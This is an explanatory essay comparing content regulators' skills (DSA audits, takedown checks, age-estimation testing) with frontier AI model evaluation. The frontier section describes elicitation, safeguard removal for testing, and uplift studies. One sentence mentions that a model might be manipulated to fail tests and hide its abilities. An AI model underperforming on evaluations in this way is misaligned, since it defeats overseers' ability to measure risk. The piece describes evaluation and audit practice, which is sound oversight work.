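# Trust-and-safety expertise and the skills needed to evaluate frontier AI risk

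## What content regulators know and what frontier oversight asks

Trust and safety is the work of writing and enforcing rules against abuse on an online service. It includes policy, moderation, investigation and appeals. Companies do this work on their own services, and in a growing number of countries a public body, called a content regulator, enforces online safety law against them. Examples are Ofcom in the United Kingdom, the eSafety Commissioner in Australia, and the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act in the European Union.

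Frontier oversight is newer than content regulation. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Overseers check, on the public's behalf, whether these models could cause severe harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, and whether their developers have dealt with that danger. Much of this work relies on model evaluations, which are tests designed to measure what a model can do or tends to do.

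In both content regulation and frontier AI oversight, public officials question technology companies about their products. Whether the same official could do both jobs depends on the skills each kind of expert has learned.

### How trust and safety became an occupation

The phrase "trust and safety" comes from online shopping. *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, by Cryst, Grossman and colleagues, cites a 1999 press release in which the auction site eBay announced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program" with escrow services and customer support. In 2002 eBay put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a "Rules, Trust and Safety" team to spot fraud before money changed hands. *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"* (Guarna, 2026) describes eBay between 1995 and 2007 as a laboratory whose practices other platforms later adopted. Guarna argues that eBay needed central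 control over its users as it grew from a startup into a public multinational, and that the language of protection made this control acceptable to a community that had expected to govern itself.

In the 1990s, before the work was called moderation, the owners of websites and chat rooms deleted posts and blocked spammers by hand, often without published rules or any way to appeal. According to TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, a history from the field's professional association, almost no technology company had a dedicated team before the early 2000s. That changed with social media, because Facebook, YouTube and Twitter carried so much material from their users that they had to moderate it to stay in business. By the mid-2010s, the biggest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors moderating content (Citron and Waldman 2026, *The Evolution of Trust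 and Safety*).

*Trust and Safety's Blindspots* (Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte, 2025) describes how the law developed in stages. A 1996 American statute gave companies immunity for what their users posted and left them free to moderate. Companies then wrote their own rules, often much stricter than the law. Finally, the Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 turned voluntary practice into legal duty. Content regulators therefore check work that companies had already been doing for about two decades, with established job titles, metrics and habits.

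Trust-and-safety work requires no degree or licence, and the people who do it have no common training. For *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 current or former professionals, most of them in North America and many at manager or director level. Of the 27 who mentioned what they had studied, eight named political science, six social work or psychology, five computer science and four law. Interviewees described skills such as seeking out several perspectives and collaborating under pressure. Most people in the field are not content moderators, and large companies divide the work among specialised teams. Stamos (2026) lists twelve kinds of team in a Stanford lecture, *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety*. Some write policy or answer police requests, while others train detection software, measure how much abuse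 there is, or trace networks of offenders. "Trust-and-safety expertise" can therefore mean a lawyer's skill or a data scientist's, and the difference matters when someone proposes to apply it in another field.

Stamos also describes a profession in crisis, with large platforms cutting teams in 2024 and 2025 while legal obligations grew. Citron and Waldman see the profession changing rather than collapsing, as its work turns into compliance and paperwork.

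### The work of a content regulator

Much of a regulator's work depends on classifying content. Under the Online Safety Act, a post counts as illegal if there are reasonable grounds to infer that it meets both the conduct and state-of-mind elements of an offence, and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence. This is a lower standard than the criminal courts' "beyond reasonable doubt". Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) explains how to apply the test, with fifteen chapters on offences from terrorism to animal cruelty. A video that shows a violent attack is not necessarily illegal, but it may be if it encourages terrorism. The platform makes the judgement and Ofcom may check its approach, and both tasks require a good knowledge of criminal law and the ability to infer intent from a few lines of text and their context. Australian law instead takes its classes of restricted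 material from the country's system for classifying films and publications.

Other staff assess a platform's moderation as a whole. Ofcom (2026) announced in October that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it responds when users flag suspected hate and terror content. Ofcom staff have to judge whether the figures in such a report are misleading.

Age checks are a third line of work. Ofcom requires pornography services to use "highly effective" methods to check that visitors are adults. Its *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) records that it investigated more than 80 such sites in the year to March 2026. Ofcom must also assess how services have used the checks and how well the checks have worked, which it does in its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026*.

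Regulators also handle takedowns, and the Australian regulator, eSafety, can do more in individual cases. In 2024–25 it received 3,406 complaints about the cyberbullying of children and found 3,173 of them valid, according to its *LOG 183 Document Set* (2026), a freedom of information release. Of the valid complaints, 1,389 met the statutory threshold, and eSafety issued two formal removal notices. The figures do not show what happened to the rest, but the small number of notices is consistent with a practice described in eSafety's *Log 204 Document Set* (2026): staff often ask platforms informally to remove material, because this is generally faster. Making these requests is a practical skill, and much of it involves dealing with people. When eSafety advertises for investigators of image-based abuse, it asks for someone who can handle many reports at once, decide which are urgent, and give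 compassionate advice to the people who made them.

Ofcom has no power to resolve individual complaints about online safety, but it uses them as intelligence. It has set up a data and intelligence team to combine them with research and with evidence from outside organisations.

### The work of a frontier evaluator

The British government tests frontier models through a separate body, the AI Security Institute. The institute described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in its first year, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The models of that time are long out of date, but the paper is still a useful description of the tasks.

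Evaluators start by mapping a path from something an AI system can do to a harm in the world, such as from skill at coding to an attack on critical infrastructure. They try to decide in advance how capable a system would have to be before someone should act. They also have to choose which systems to test. In its first year the institute concentrated on those likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power needed to train them as a rough guide, and it admitted that this could miss dangerous systems.

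In the cheapest tests, evaluators put a large set of questions to the model, and a second language model marks the answers using a scheme written by subject specialists. The evaluators compare its marks with those of human experts. In other tests, the model works as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task with many steps. The institute often uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent must find a token hidden in a target computer system. Specialists may also probe a model by hand for its abilities and for weaknesses in its safeguards, the measures that stop people from misusing those abilities. The slowest method is an uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with tools they already had, such as internet search. Because nobody can safely run the harmful task, the evaluators need a harmless substitute, and a biologist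 or security specialist has to help them show that it is a fair one.

A model may score poorly because it lacks the ability being tested or because the testers didn't try hard enough to draw it out. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get a model's best performance, which can involve rewording prompts, adding tools, training the model further or breaking its safeguards. If testers tune these methods on the same tasks they later score, the score will overstate the model's ability, so they use separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

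Outsiders cannot do all this with the public version of the product. The institute wanted a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wanted to be able to switch off other safeguards and train the model further, to have regular technical discussions with the developer's staff, and to see the results of the company's own tests. An evaluator has to understand what a developer discloses about how it built the system and plans to release it, and notice what is missing.

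Even so, the institute thought the science was too new for anyone to certify a system as safe. Its staff were developing the methods as they worked, without the two decades of company practice that content regulators could draw on.

### Why the two jobs now meet

Content regulators have begun to handle AI cases under laws written mainly for social media. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X after reports that people were using its Grok chatbot to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. It has also acted against Novi, which has a companion chatbot, over age checks. eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026) describes Australian rules under which services must be able to detect and remove unlawful material, whether or not AI generated it. The Australian codes cover generating child sexual exploitation material as well as distributing it. Research has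 followed, including Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), on how people in the UK use AI companions. Recent British legislation may also bring more AI services under the Online Safety Act, according to CADE's *Ofcom outlines broader enforcement priorities under UK Online Safety Act*.

Each of these cases involves a harm the agency already knew, such as an intimate image or a child on an adult service, but the involvement of a model is new. None concerns weapons or hacking. Stamos teaches generative AI as one more "surface", or entry point for abuse, alongside social networks and games, but warns that in this case the platform itself produces the harmful material.

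A government that wants frontier models checked for severe risks can build a new agency or give the task to one that already has investigators, staff who work on AI, and experience getting information out of large technology companies. The second option is attractive, and it makes sense if the agency knows how to evaluate those risks.

### Six questions for comparing the tasks

Tasks in the two fields can share a name, such as "risk assessment", and still need different people. Six questions help tell the tasks apart.

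1. What does the expert examine? It may be an item, such as one post; a system, meaning the rules, staff and software with which a platform handles items by the million; or a model. Ofcom's guidance already separates items from systems. A takedown decision concerns one piece of content, whereas a risk assessment deals in probabilities, so a service that offers livestreaming should recognise that abusers may use it even if it cannot name a single abusive stream. With a model there is a further difficulty, since its outputs do not exist until somebody prompts it.

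2. Is there ground truth, a known correct answer against which to score the result? A person has a date of birth, and an agent either finds the hidden flag or does not. With ground truth an examiner can work out a detector's recall (the share of harmful items it catches) and its precision (the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful). Without it, these numbers rest on somebody's judgement. Sometimes a reference set stops being enough. Platforms find known images of child abuse by matching digital fingerprints, and as Stamos points out, a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file.

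3. Does the check come before or after harm? The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in Gilbert + Tobin's *What eSafety v X Corp tells us about online safety in Australia*, calls Australian regulation of specific material largely reactive, because of the sheer scale of what is online. An official who acts on a complaint has a victim and a piece of evidence. An evaluator who tests a model before release has neither, and has to argue from a substitute task to an event that may never happen.

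4. Who is the adversary? It could be a spammer who changes tactics every week, a teenager trying to pass for an adult, a company with reasons to look good, or a well-funded group of hackers. The AI Security Institute added the possibility that a system might be manipulated to fail particular tests, which would hide what it can do.

5. What subject knowledge does the task need? For some tasks a capable generalist can manage after a briefing. Others need years of criminal law, virology, network security or machine learning, and a person without them may not realise that a result is wrong.

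6. Who holds the evidence? A victim can send in a screenshot. Moderation records sit with the platform, and Ofcom fined one pornography company £30,000 for not answering its requests for information. The most revealing versions of a model sit with its developer, while details of real attackers' methods may be in the hands of the security services. Legal power helps to obtain such material, but an official must first know that it exists and what to ask for.

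The answers help to place a skill in one of three grades. A skill carries over in full if the person can do the new task with their existing methods after, at most, an introduction to the new product. It carries over in part if the method still applies but the person must retrain first, for example if someone who knows statistics well has to learn how to elicit a model's abilities. It does not carry over if the experience gives the person no advantage over any other able recruit, and the agency has to hire someone else. Each grade applies to a particular skill and task, never to a whole agency. The comparison also applies in the other direction, since a biologist who can design an uplift study may be unable to tell whether a particular post amounts to a criminal threat.

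## Auditing a platform's moderation and takedowns

A moderator or a program first classifies a post by which rule it breaks, if any, then picks a consequence, such as removing the post, limiting its reach or suspending the account. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports that moderators at the outsourcing firms that do much of this work typically review hundreds of items a day, spend seconds on each, and have to memorise complex policies that change frequently.

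To get a more reliable answer to compare these decisions with, auditors usually have experienced reviewers label a set of posts again without seeing the first decision. Experienced reviewers also disagree with each other, and a high rate of agreement can mislead when most posts are harmless. Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 posts out of 100, and 5 of those posts are the same. They agree on 90 of the 100 posts, but on only a third of the 15 that at least one of them flagged. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement expected by chance, is 0.44 here, where 1 is perfect agreement.

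The European Union's Digital Services Act normally requires a platform that restricts a post to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts, cite the law or term of service at issue, and disclose any use of automated tools. An auditor can check that it is complete without deciding whether the moderator was right, which is much harder.

### BDO's audit of X

The Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, each must pay an independent auditor to check whether it has complied. For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

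The accounting firm BDO audited X for the period from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) lists the procedures for each duty, including those covering X's terms of service, handling of notices about illegal content, complaints system, advertising and published moderation figures. Of the 75 requirements, BDO gave no opinion on ten because the European Commission was already investigating X over them. For another 14, no relevant case had come up during the period, so the auditors looked only at how X had designed its process. BDO reached a positive conclusion on the remaining 51, in some cases with comments.

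Before testing, the auditors rated each duty for three risks: that the nature of the service made a breach likely, that X's controls would fail to catch it, and that the audit would miss it too. The Act also uses words such as "promptly" and "without undue delay", which need definitions before anyone can test compliance. BDO left these to X, whose management was responsible for interpreting the duties and developing benchmarks. X defined "undue delay" in confirming receipt of a notice as more than seven days, and "promptly" telling the police about a threat to life as within 24 hours. The Act also requires a platform to enforce its rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", which X defined as following its own policies.

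The auditors then questioned X's staff, watched processes in operation, and examined records and documents. For example, they watched a demonstration of the form for reporting illegal content and saw that nobody could submit it with required fields empty, which is sound evidence about the form. To check that X enforced its rules diligently and objectively, they asked staff and then read X's rules page and terms of service. BDO lists no individual moderation decisions among its evidence for this duty, but it still reached a positive conclusion.

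The test of X's published moderation figures has the same weakness. The auditors confirmed that the report contained the required numbers, such as notices received, median response times and decisions reversed on appeal. None of the eleven steps listed for this duty describes recalculating a figure from the underlying records. The law also requires indicators of how accurate the automated tools are, but no step mentions checking them.

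Readers can't easily tell how BDO chose items to test, because the published version blanks out many descriptions of what the auditors inspected and the appendix on sampling methodology gives no sample sizes. The auditors also didn't set a tolerated error rate for the notice and moderation duties, writing that the nature of each obligation made one inapplicable. The overall opinion was negative only because they couldn't assess ten duties, and would otherwise have been "positive with comments".

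### EY's samples of Google's notices

Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) describes how the accounting firm EY audited Google Search, YouTube, Google Maps, Google Play and Google Shopping over the year to May 2025. A service failed a duty if its controls had not been properly designed and working for at least 95% of the period, or if the actual or projected error rate was above 5%. Other significant faults could also lead to a failure.

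A platform that rejects a report of illegal content must tell the sender how to challenge the decision. EY tested 30 cases for Maps, Play and Shopping, and the reply lacked this information in two of them, an error rate of 6.7%, so the services failed. EY also tested ten notices that YouTube received from "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports a platform must handle first. YouTube was too slow with three of them.

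Together, the five services passed on 331 of 352 obligations. Google objected that a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative, even if it concerns an isolated mistake, a gap in documentation or a problem fixed during the year. It said it had already remedied 18 of the 21 failures. It attributed the missing information in the two replies to human error, and responded by updating its guidelines and improving its quality checks.

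The statistics support part of this objection. If the 30 cases were a random sample, two failures are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.8% to 22%, at 95% confidence, so EY could not show from the sample alone that the rate was above 5%. But a sample of 30 is too small to clear a company either. Even if all 30 replies had been correct, the true error rate could still have been as high as 9.5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, an auditor needs a sample of 59 with no errors. Auditors also look at how a process is designed, not just the count, but readers should not treat a pass on 30 items as a measurement of the error rate.

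### Recall and precision when harm is rare

An examiner can check a reply to a notice by seeing whether it contains the required information. Testing detection software is harder, because the examiner wants to know about harmful posts that nobody has reported. The examiner needs both the software's recall (the share of harmful posts it catches) and its precision (the share of its flags that are correct).

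A hypothetical platform has 1,000,000 posts, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its detector catches 90% of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,890 posts the detector flags, 900 are harmful, so its precision is about 8%. Precision is this low because the base rate is low, with 999 harmless posts for every harmful one. The detector wrongly flags only about 1% of harmless posts, but that 1% outnumbers all the harmful posts. If 100,000 of the million posts were harmful, the same detector's precision would be about 91%. It would reach 50% precision at the original base rate only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 0.09% of harmless posts.

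Overall accuracy is close to useless here, because a program that never flags anything would get 99.9% of posts right and catch nothing, while the detector gets 98.99% right. Precision affects what a platform can reasonably do with a flag. Automatically deleting every flagged post would remove 9,990 innocent posts, whereas a moderator who checks 500 items a day would need about 22 days to review the queue.

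Companies tend to publish figures on the content they acted on, but not on what they missed. TikTok's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* (2025) gives an accuracy rate of 99.2% for its removal of rule-breaking content in Europe in the first half of 2025, when it removed more than 27 million items. If that rate measures precision, about 216,000 removals were mistakes. The rate does not show how much rule-breaking content TikTok missed. Scott and Jahangir's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026) notes that TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, but that it is unclear whether this was all the synthetic content on the platform.

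Ofcom's codes of practice for illegal content address this trade-off. Ofcom asks certain services to compare uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse material. The comparison is approximate so that it can catch cropped or compressed copies, and the platform decides how close a match must be. A looser setting raises recall and lowers precision. Ofcom sets no minimum for either but asks for an appropriate balance, which depends partly on how common the material is on the service and how many matches turn out to be false. It also expects human moderators to review an appropriate proportion of matches. To judge a platform's choice, an Ofcom official has to ask how the company built its test set and whether harmful items were as rare in it as they are on the service. A detector tested on equal numbers of harmful and harmless images will seem far more precise than it is in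 use.

### What a clean sample can prove

An examiner who doesn't trust the detector can draw posts at random and have people read them. Suppose they read 3,000 posts and find no violations. If the true rate of violations is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The examiner can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. A shortcut for estimating this limit, the "rule of three", is to divide 3 by the number of posts checked.

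On a platform with a million posts, 0.1% is 1,000 posts, as many as all the harmful posts in the example above. A clean sample of 3,000 is therefore weak evidence that the platform is moderating effectively. To lower the limit to one post in a million, the examiner would have to read about three million posts without finding a violation.

Measuring recall this way is harder still, because it requires finding harmful posts that the detector missed. In the example, 100 of these are among the 989,110 unflagged posts. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged posts would contain none of them about three times out of four. Examiners can improve on this by sampling more heavily from posts that the software scored just below its threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They can also test the detector on known harmful examples, though this measures recall only for the kinds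 of harm they thought to include.

These calculations assume that the sample is random, that the platform supplied a complete list of posts, and that the reviewers recognise a violation when they see one. If they miss half of the violations, the limit from a clean sample of 3,000 doubles to 0.2%. A machine-learning evaluator would already know this elementary mathematics but would find reading the posts harder, because it requires knowing the platform's rules and the languages, and often the slang, of the people who wrote them.

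### Checking a 48-hour takedown

Takedown duties are easier to test when the law sets a specific deadline. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law enacted in May 2025, gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate image published without the subject's consent, whether the image is real or AI-generated. Platforms have had to comply since May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the requirement.

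The examiner first checks whether a distressed person could find and complete the request process. The examiner then identifies the valid requests in the platform's log. A valid request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that there was no consent, and contact details. For each one, the examiner compares the time of receipt with the time of removal. The 48-hour limit includes weekends, so the deadline for a request that arrives at 6 pm on Friday is 6 pm on Sunday. A platform could make its removals look faster by counting only from when a moderator opens the request, so the examiner also compares the log with the server's record of arrivals.

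An average response time can hide long delays. If 95 requests take 10 hours each and five take 200 hours, the mean is 19.5 hours, which is well within the limit, even though five people waited more than eight days. The examiner should also sample the requests that the platform rejected as invalid, since a platform that rejects difficult requests can still have an excellent record on the rest. Because the Act requires reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, the examiner must also check whether the same image is still available elsewhere on the service.

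Some failures leave no entry in the log, for example when the form crashes or a victim gives up halfway through. To find these, an examiner needs complaints from victims or test requests from outside. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports people facing online abuse, ran such a test under European law. Between April 2024 and July 2025 it reported illegal content to very large platforms, then used their complaint systems and the out-of-court dispute process. It found serious deficiencies in how the platforms applied the new rules.

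Most of this work requires patience with records and some suspicion of timestamps. Consent is harder to check, because a platform usually has only the requester's word for it and little time to learn more within 48 hours. An examiner who measures only speed may reward a platform for deleting lawful images on request.

### Criticisms of the audits

Critics of the European audits say they depend on what the company chooses to show. BDO consulted no third parties about X. Scott and Jahangir note that the published reports do not address whether firms are keeping users safe. The main reply is that auditors have a legal right to see data and premises that outsiders cannot, whereas a group such as HateAid knows only about its own cases. An auditor can also report that evidence is missing. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that FTI Consulting, which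 audited X in 2024, declined to reach a conclusion on whether X had kept the documents behind its risk assessment because it could not verify that they existed.

A further objection is that auditors use inconsistent methods. EY set an error threshold of 5% for Google's handling of notices, while BDO set none for X's, so a reader cannot compare the two results. Platforms also write many of the benchmarks themselves. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts the publication of these benchmarks among the useful disclosures in the first reports. Publication at least lets outsiders see that "objective" meant "in line with company policy". Albert found that auditors were most cautious about the duty to assess and reduce broad risks to society, for which no settled standard exists. They mostly checked whether the company had a documented process. In their defence, the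 only alternative without a standard was to give a personal opinion.

The third criticism is that the platform picks and pays its auditor. FTI Consulting was the only firm to give negative conclusions on risk management in the first round. For instance, X leaves borderline posts up but limits their reach, and FTI faulted it for treating this policy only as a protection when it might also create risk. X declined to implement FTI's recommendations and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO belongs to an industry group that in many cases advises auditors to withhold judgement on duties the Commission is investigating. Albert sees a danger that this will make audits fail where people most need them.

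The auditors say they withheld judgement because the Commission may hold relevant evidence they have not seen. The Act does not require a platform to keep the same auditor, and some other European audit rules force companies to rotate. BDO states that its fee did not depend on the result. Paying for an audit does not guarantee a favourable opinion. EY gave all five Google services a negative overall opinion, and in 2026 FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, as Scott and Jahangir report.

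Still, the failures that EY found at Google were mostly easy to establish, such as missing translations or incomplete replies, and all five services passed, with comments, the audit of their duty to assess systemic risks. That fits Albert's account better than the auditors'. The European Commission, at least, doesn't have to accept an auditor's view. In October 2025 it announced its own preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram lacked simple ways to report illegal content and effective ways to challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

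### Harm that has already happened

These methods will soon apply to a leading AI product. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. The extra duties apply from the end of December. An auditor who has tested notices and complaints at X could test them at ChatGPT with little retraining. Someone trained in model evaluation could handle the sampling, but would first have to learn what the law requires of a notice and where a platform's records tend to contain errors.

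Every check described here relies on records of past events (posts, notices, requests or replies), and those events must be common enough to appear in a sample. If an auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen chatbot conversations and finds none in which the model helped someone build a weapon, the rate is probably below 0.1%. On a service with ten million conversations a day, that could still mean up to 10,000 such conversations daily, and a single one could be enough for a disaster. Before a model is released, there are no user conversations to read.

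## Testing age checks

An examiner can find the mistakes in an age check before they harm users. In facial age estimation, a machine-learning model estimates a user's age from a selfie. Before any service adopts the model, the examiner can run it on thousands of photographs of people with known birthdays and count the errors. This is the closest that content regulation comes to evaluating a machine-learning model.

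### What Ofcom asks of an age check

"Age assurance" covers every way of establishing or estimating a user's age, from matching a passport to analysing a face. Ofcom requires "highly effective" checks from pornography services and from services that allow certain other material harmful to children. Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* lists four criteria for these checks. The method must be technically accurate, getting ages right in tests. It must be robust enough to cope with real conditions, such as poor lighting or a child who holds up a photograph of an adult. It must be reliable, giving consistent results from trustworthy evidence. It must also be fair, without much larger errors for some groups than for others.

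Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counted more than 69 million checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Of the children whom a service asked to verify their age, 43% encountered a highly effective check in January 2026, up from 25% in July 2025, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026). The ten most popular pornography sites in the UK all had checks, but almost half of the pornography services that children visited had none.

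Ofcom also found that some services had skipped steps in its guidance. Some lacked liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. Others had not set a "challenge age", a threshold above the legal limit that allows for error.

Ofcom had its most serious doubts about age inference. *Age assurance Ofcom publishes report*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, explains that platforms using this method ask users their age, then analyse their activity to judge whether they are children. Ofcom thinks some of these systems may have missed large numbers of children. It wants services to replace or supplement them unless they have reliable evidence that the systems work.

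### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a model's age estimates are correct on average and its errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. A 16-year-old passes a threshold of 18 if the model overestimates their age by at least two years, or 0.8 standard deviations, which happens about 21% of the time. To pass a threshold of 21, the same person needs an overestimate of at least five years, or two standard deviations, which happens about 2% of the time. But the higher threshold also turns away about 79% of 19-year-olds, who are legally adults, because they pass only if the model overestimates their age by at least two years.

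| True age | Pass at 18 | Pass at 21 | Pass at 25 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 21% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 17 | 34% | 5% | 0.07% |
| 19 | 66% | 21% | 0.8% |
| 25 | 99.7% | 95% | 50% |
| 30 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 98% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, much as adjusting a content filter trades precision against recall. The vendor has to build a better model to reduce both.

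Services can reduce the trade-off with a buffer zone. For example, a service might accept anyone whose estimated age is 21 or more, refuse anyone whose estimated age is under 15, and ask everyone in between for identification. Most of the 19-year-olds then keep their access, but give up a minute and some privacy. People without identity documents can lose access, and teenagers and recent migrants are less likely than others to have them. Deciding how many adults to inconvenience to keep out one more child is a policy judgement of a kind that content regulators make routinely.

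### Australia's trial

Australia had to consider a lower age threshold because it planned to keep under-16s off major social media platforms. Its government hired the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that certifies age checks, to run the Age Assurance Technology Trial. The trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*.

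The company describes its methods in *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part B* (2025). Its testers worked with about 1,250 to 1,300 people in 11 schools across five states and territories. They also ran at least 350 test cases with "mystery shoppers", including adults who posed as underage users. The testers tried to fool the systems by uploading still photographs, covering parts of their faces and submitting blurred images. They did not test extreme lighting or attempt a full security attack.

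Thirteen vendors took part in the age estimation strand. Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) reports 28,514 facial image tests, far more than the number of people, so the testers must have used many faces more than once. The published margins of error treat every test as independent and are probably too narrow, because a child who looks old for their age is likely to mislead several systems.

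The average error was about 3.2 years for children aged 10 to 12, 2.7 years at 13 to 15, 2.2 years at 16 and 17, and 2.4 years at 18 to 20. It rose to 3.7 years for people in their twenties. At the 16+ threshold, six vendors' systems produced these results:

| True age | Tests | Let through |
|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 13 | 1,438 | 25% |
| 13 | 1,245 | 38% |
| 14 | 1,329 | 59% |
| 15 | 374 | 73% |
| 16 | 770 | 86% |
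| 17 | 901 | 91% |
| 18 | 1,987 | 98% |

The systems let through 73% of the 15-year-olds, which suggests that they tended to overestimate teenagers' ages. If they had been as likely to underestimate ages as to overestimate them, they would have let through fewer than half. An examiner who looked only at the average error, about three years at this age, would have missed this tendency.

The real picture may be worse, because the testers left two vendors out of these results for consistently poor performance, saying that including them would have skewed the figures unfairly. That is reasonable for showing what good systems can do, but a regulator also needs to know about the bad ones on the market. The reporting is also inconsistent, with the share of 16-year-olds wrongly turned away given as 13.9% in the table and 8.5% in the accompanying text.

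The testers used a machine-learning classifier to sort faces by skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type 1 (very fair) to type 6 (very dark). The average error was 2.55 years for types 1 and 2, 2.60 for types 3 and 4, and 3.01 for types 5 and 6. They judged these differences acceptable under the "four-fifths rule", which American employment regulators devised to detect discrimination. They read the rule as allowing a group's error to be between 80% and 125% of the average across groups, and the error for types 5 and 6 was 111% of that average.

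Comparing average errors is a weak test of fairness at an age threshold. Two groups can have similar average errors even if the model overestimates ages in one and underestimates them in the other, and only the first group's children would get in. The trial's methodology included a more relevant measure, under which a gap of more than four percentage points in false positive rates was high bias. The main skin-tone analysis doesn't report these rates, though elsewhere the testers mention more false positives among people with darker skin. They acknowledge that their samples of First Nations people were too small. They describe the results for men and women as acceptably similar but give no error figures by sex, and they note lower accuracy for some women and girls near the thresholds.

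### NIST's running evaluation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an ongoing test of age estimation software. Developers anywhere in the world can submit an algorithm for free, up to once every four months. NIST treats each algorithm as a black box and keeps the test images secret, so developers can't train their models on them. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) lists both practices as principles.

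The images come from American government files, and NIST knows the true age of the person in each. They include visa photographs taken in Mexico, police mugshots, portraits from immigration interviews, and webcam pictures from border crossings, which often have poor lighting or show the face at an angle. Biometric Update's *ROC set new highs in NIST biometrics testing for age estimation* puts the collection at 11.5 million photographs, far larger than the Australian sample, but none of the people in it were teenagers trying to get past an age check on their phones.

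NIST reported in 2014 that the best age-estimation algorithm had an average error of 4.3 years and that a 17-year-old had a 29% chance of passing for 21. Performance has improved a good deal since then. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), which NIST keeps updating, measures how often software estimates that someone aged 14 to 17 is over 25. By May 2026 the lowest rate was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, for an algorithm from the German company Dermalog, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The bell curve in the example above predicts only 0.07%, even for 17-year-olds. Either the spread of errors is wider than 2.5 years or very large errors are more common than a bell curve implies, so a regulator should ask for error rates measured at the threshold rather than calculate them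 from an average error.

The same update shows how much results can vary by sex. Onfido's algorithm wrongly turned away 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men, among the lowest rates so far. NIST also compares results by region of birth, which it uses as an indicator of ethnicity. In February 2026, the lowest average error for South Asian women was 2.5 years, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. In May, Innovatrics brought its error for East African men and women below 3.5 years. NIST highlights results above that level in yellow.

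No single ranking shows which product is best for every use. One of NIST's tables averages 26 figures, one for each sex at each of 13 ages, as Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* explains. A social network that cares mainly about 15-year-olds needs a different average. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, finds that the ranking changes with the demographic group, the image resolution, the threshold and the weight given to each age.

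### Criticism of the Australian trial

John Pane, chair of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025. He objected to the preliminary findings and press release the project had published in June. In *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report released*, the group says the final report vindicated its criticisms, one of which was that the evidence contradicted some claims in favour of the technology.

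In the trade press, Biometric Update's *AATT advisory board member critiques age assurance trial with hyperbole* defended the trial before the final report came out. It argued that Pane was complaining about a lack of evidence when the evidence had not yet been released. It also argued that the trial was meant to find out whether age assurance could be done in Australia, and that one deployable product would be enough to show that it could. The testers call it a fundamental misunderstanding to expect age estimation to enforce an exact age without a buffer or a margin of error. In Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A*, they say they are neutral on policy and could not give all 48 participants any kind of clearance.

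This is a fair defence of the narrow finding, but it doesn't support the Australian government's announcement that the trial had found the technology "effective in protecting young Australians" from inappropriate content. The testers measured how well systems sorted people by age, not whether children saw less harmful material.

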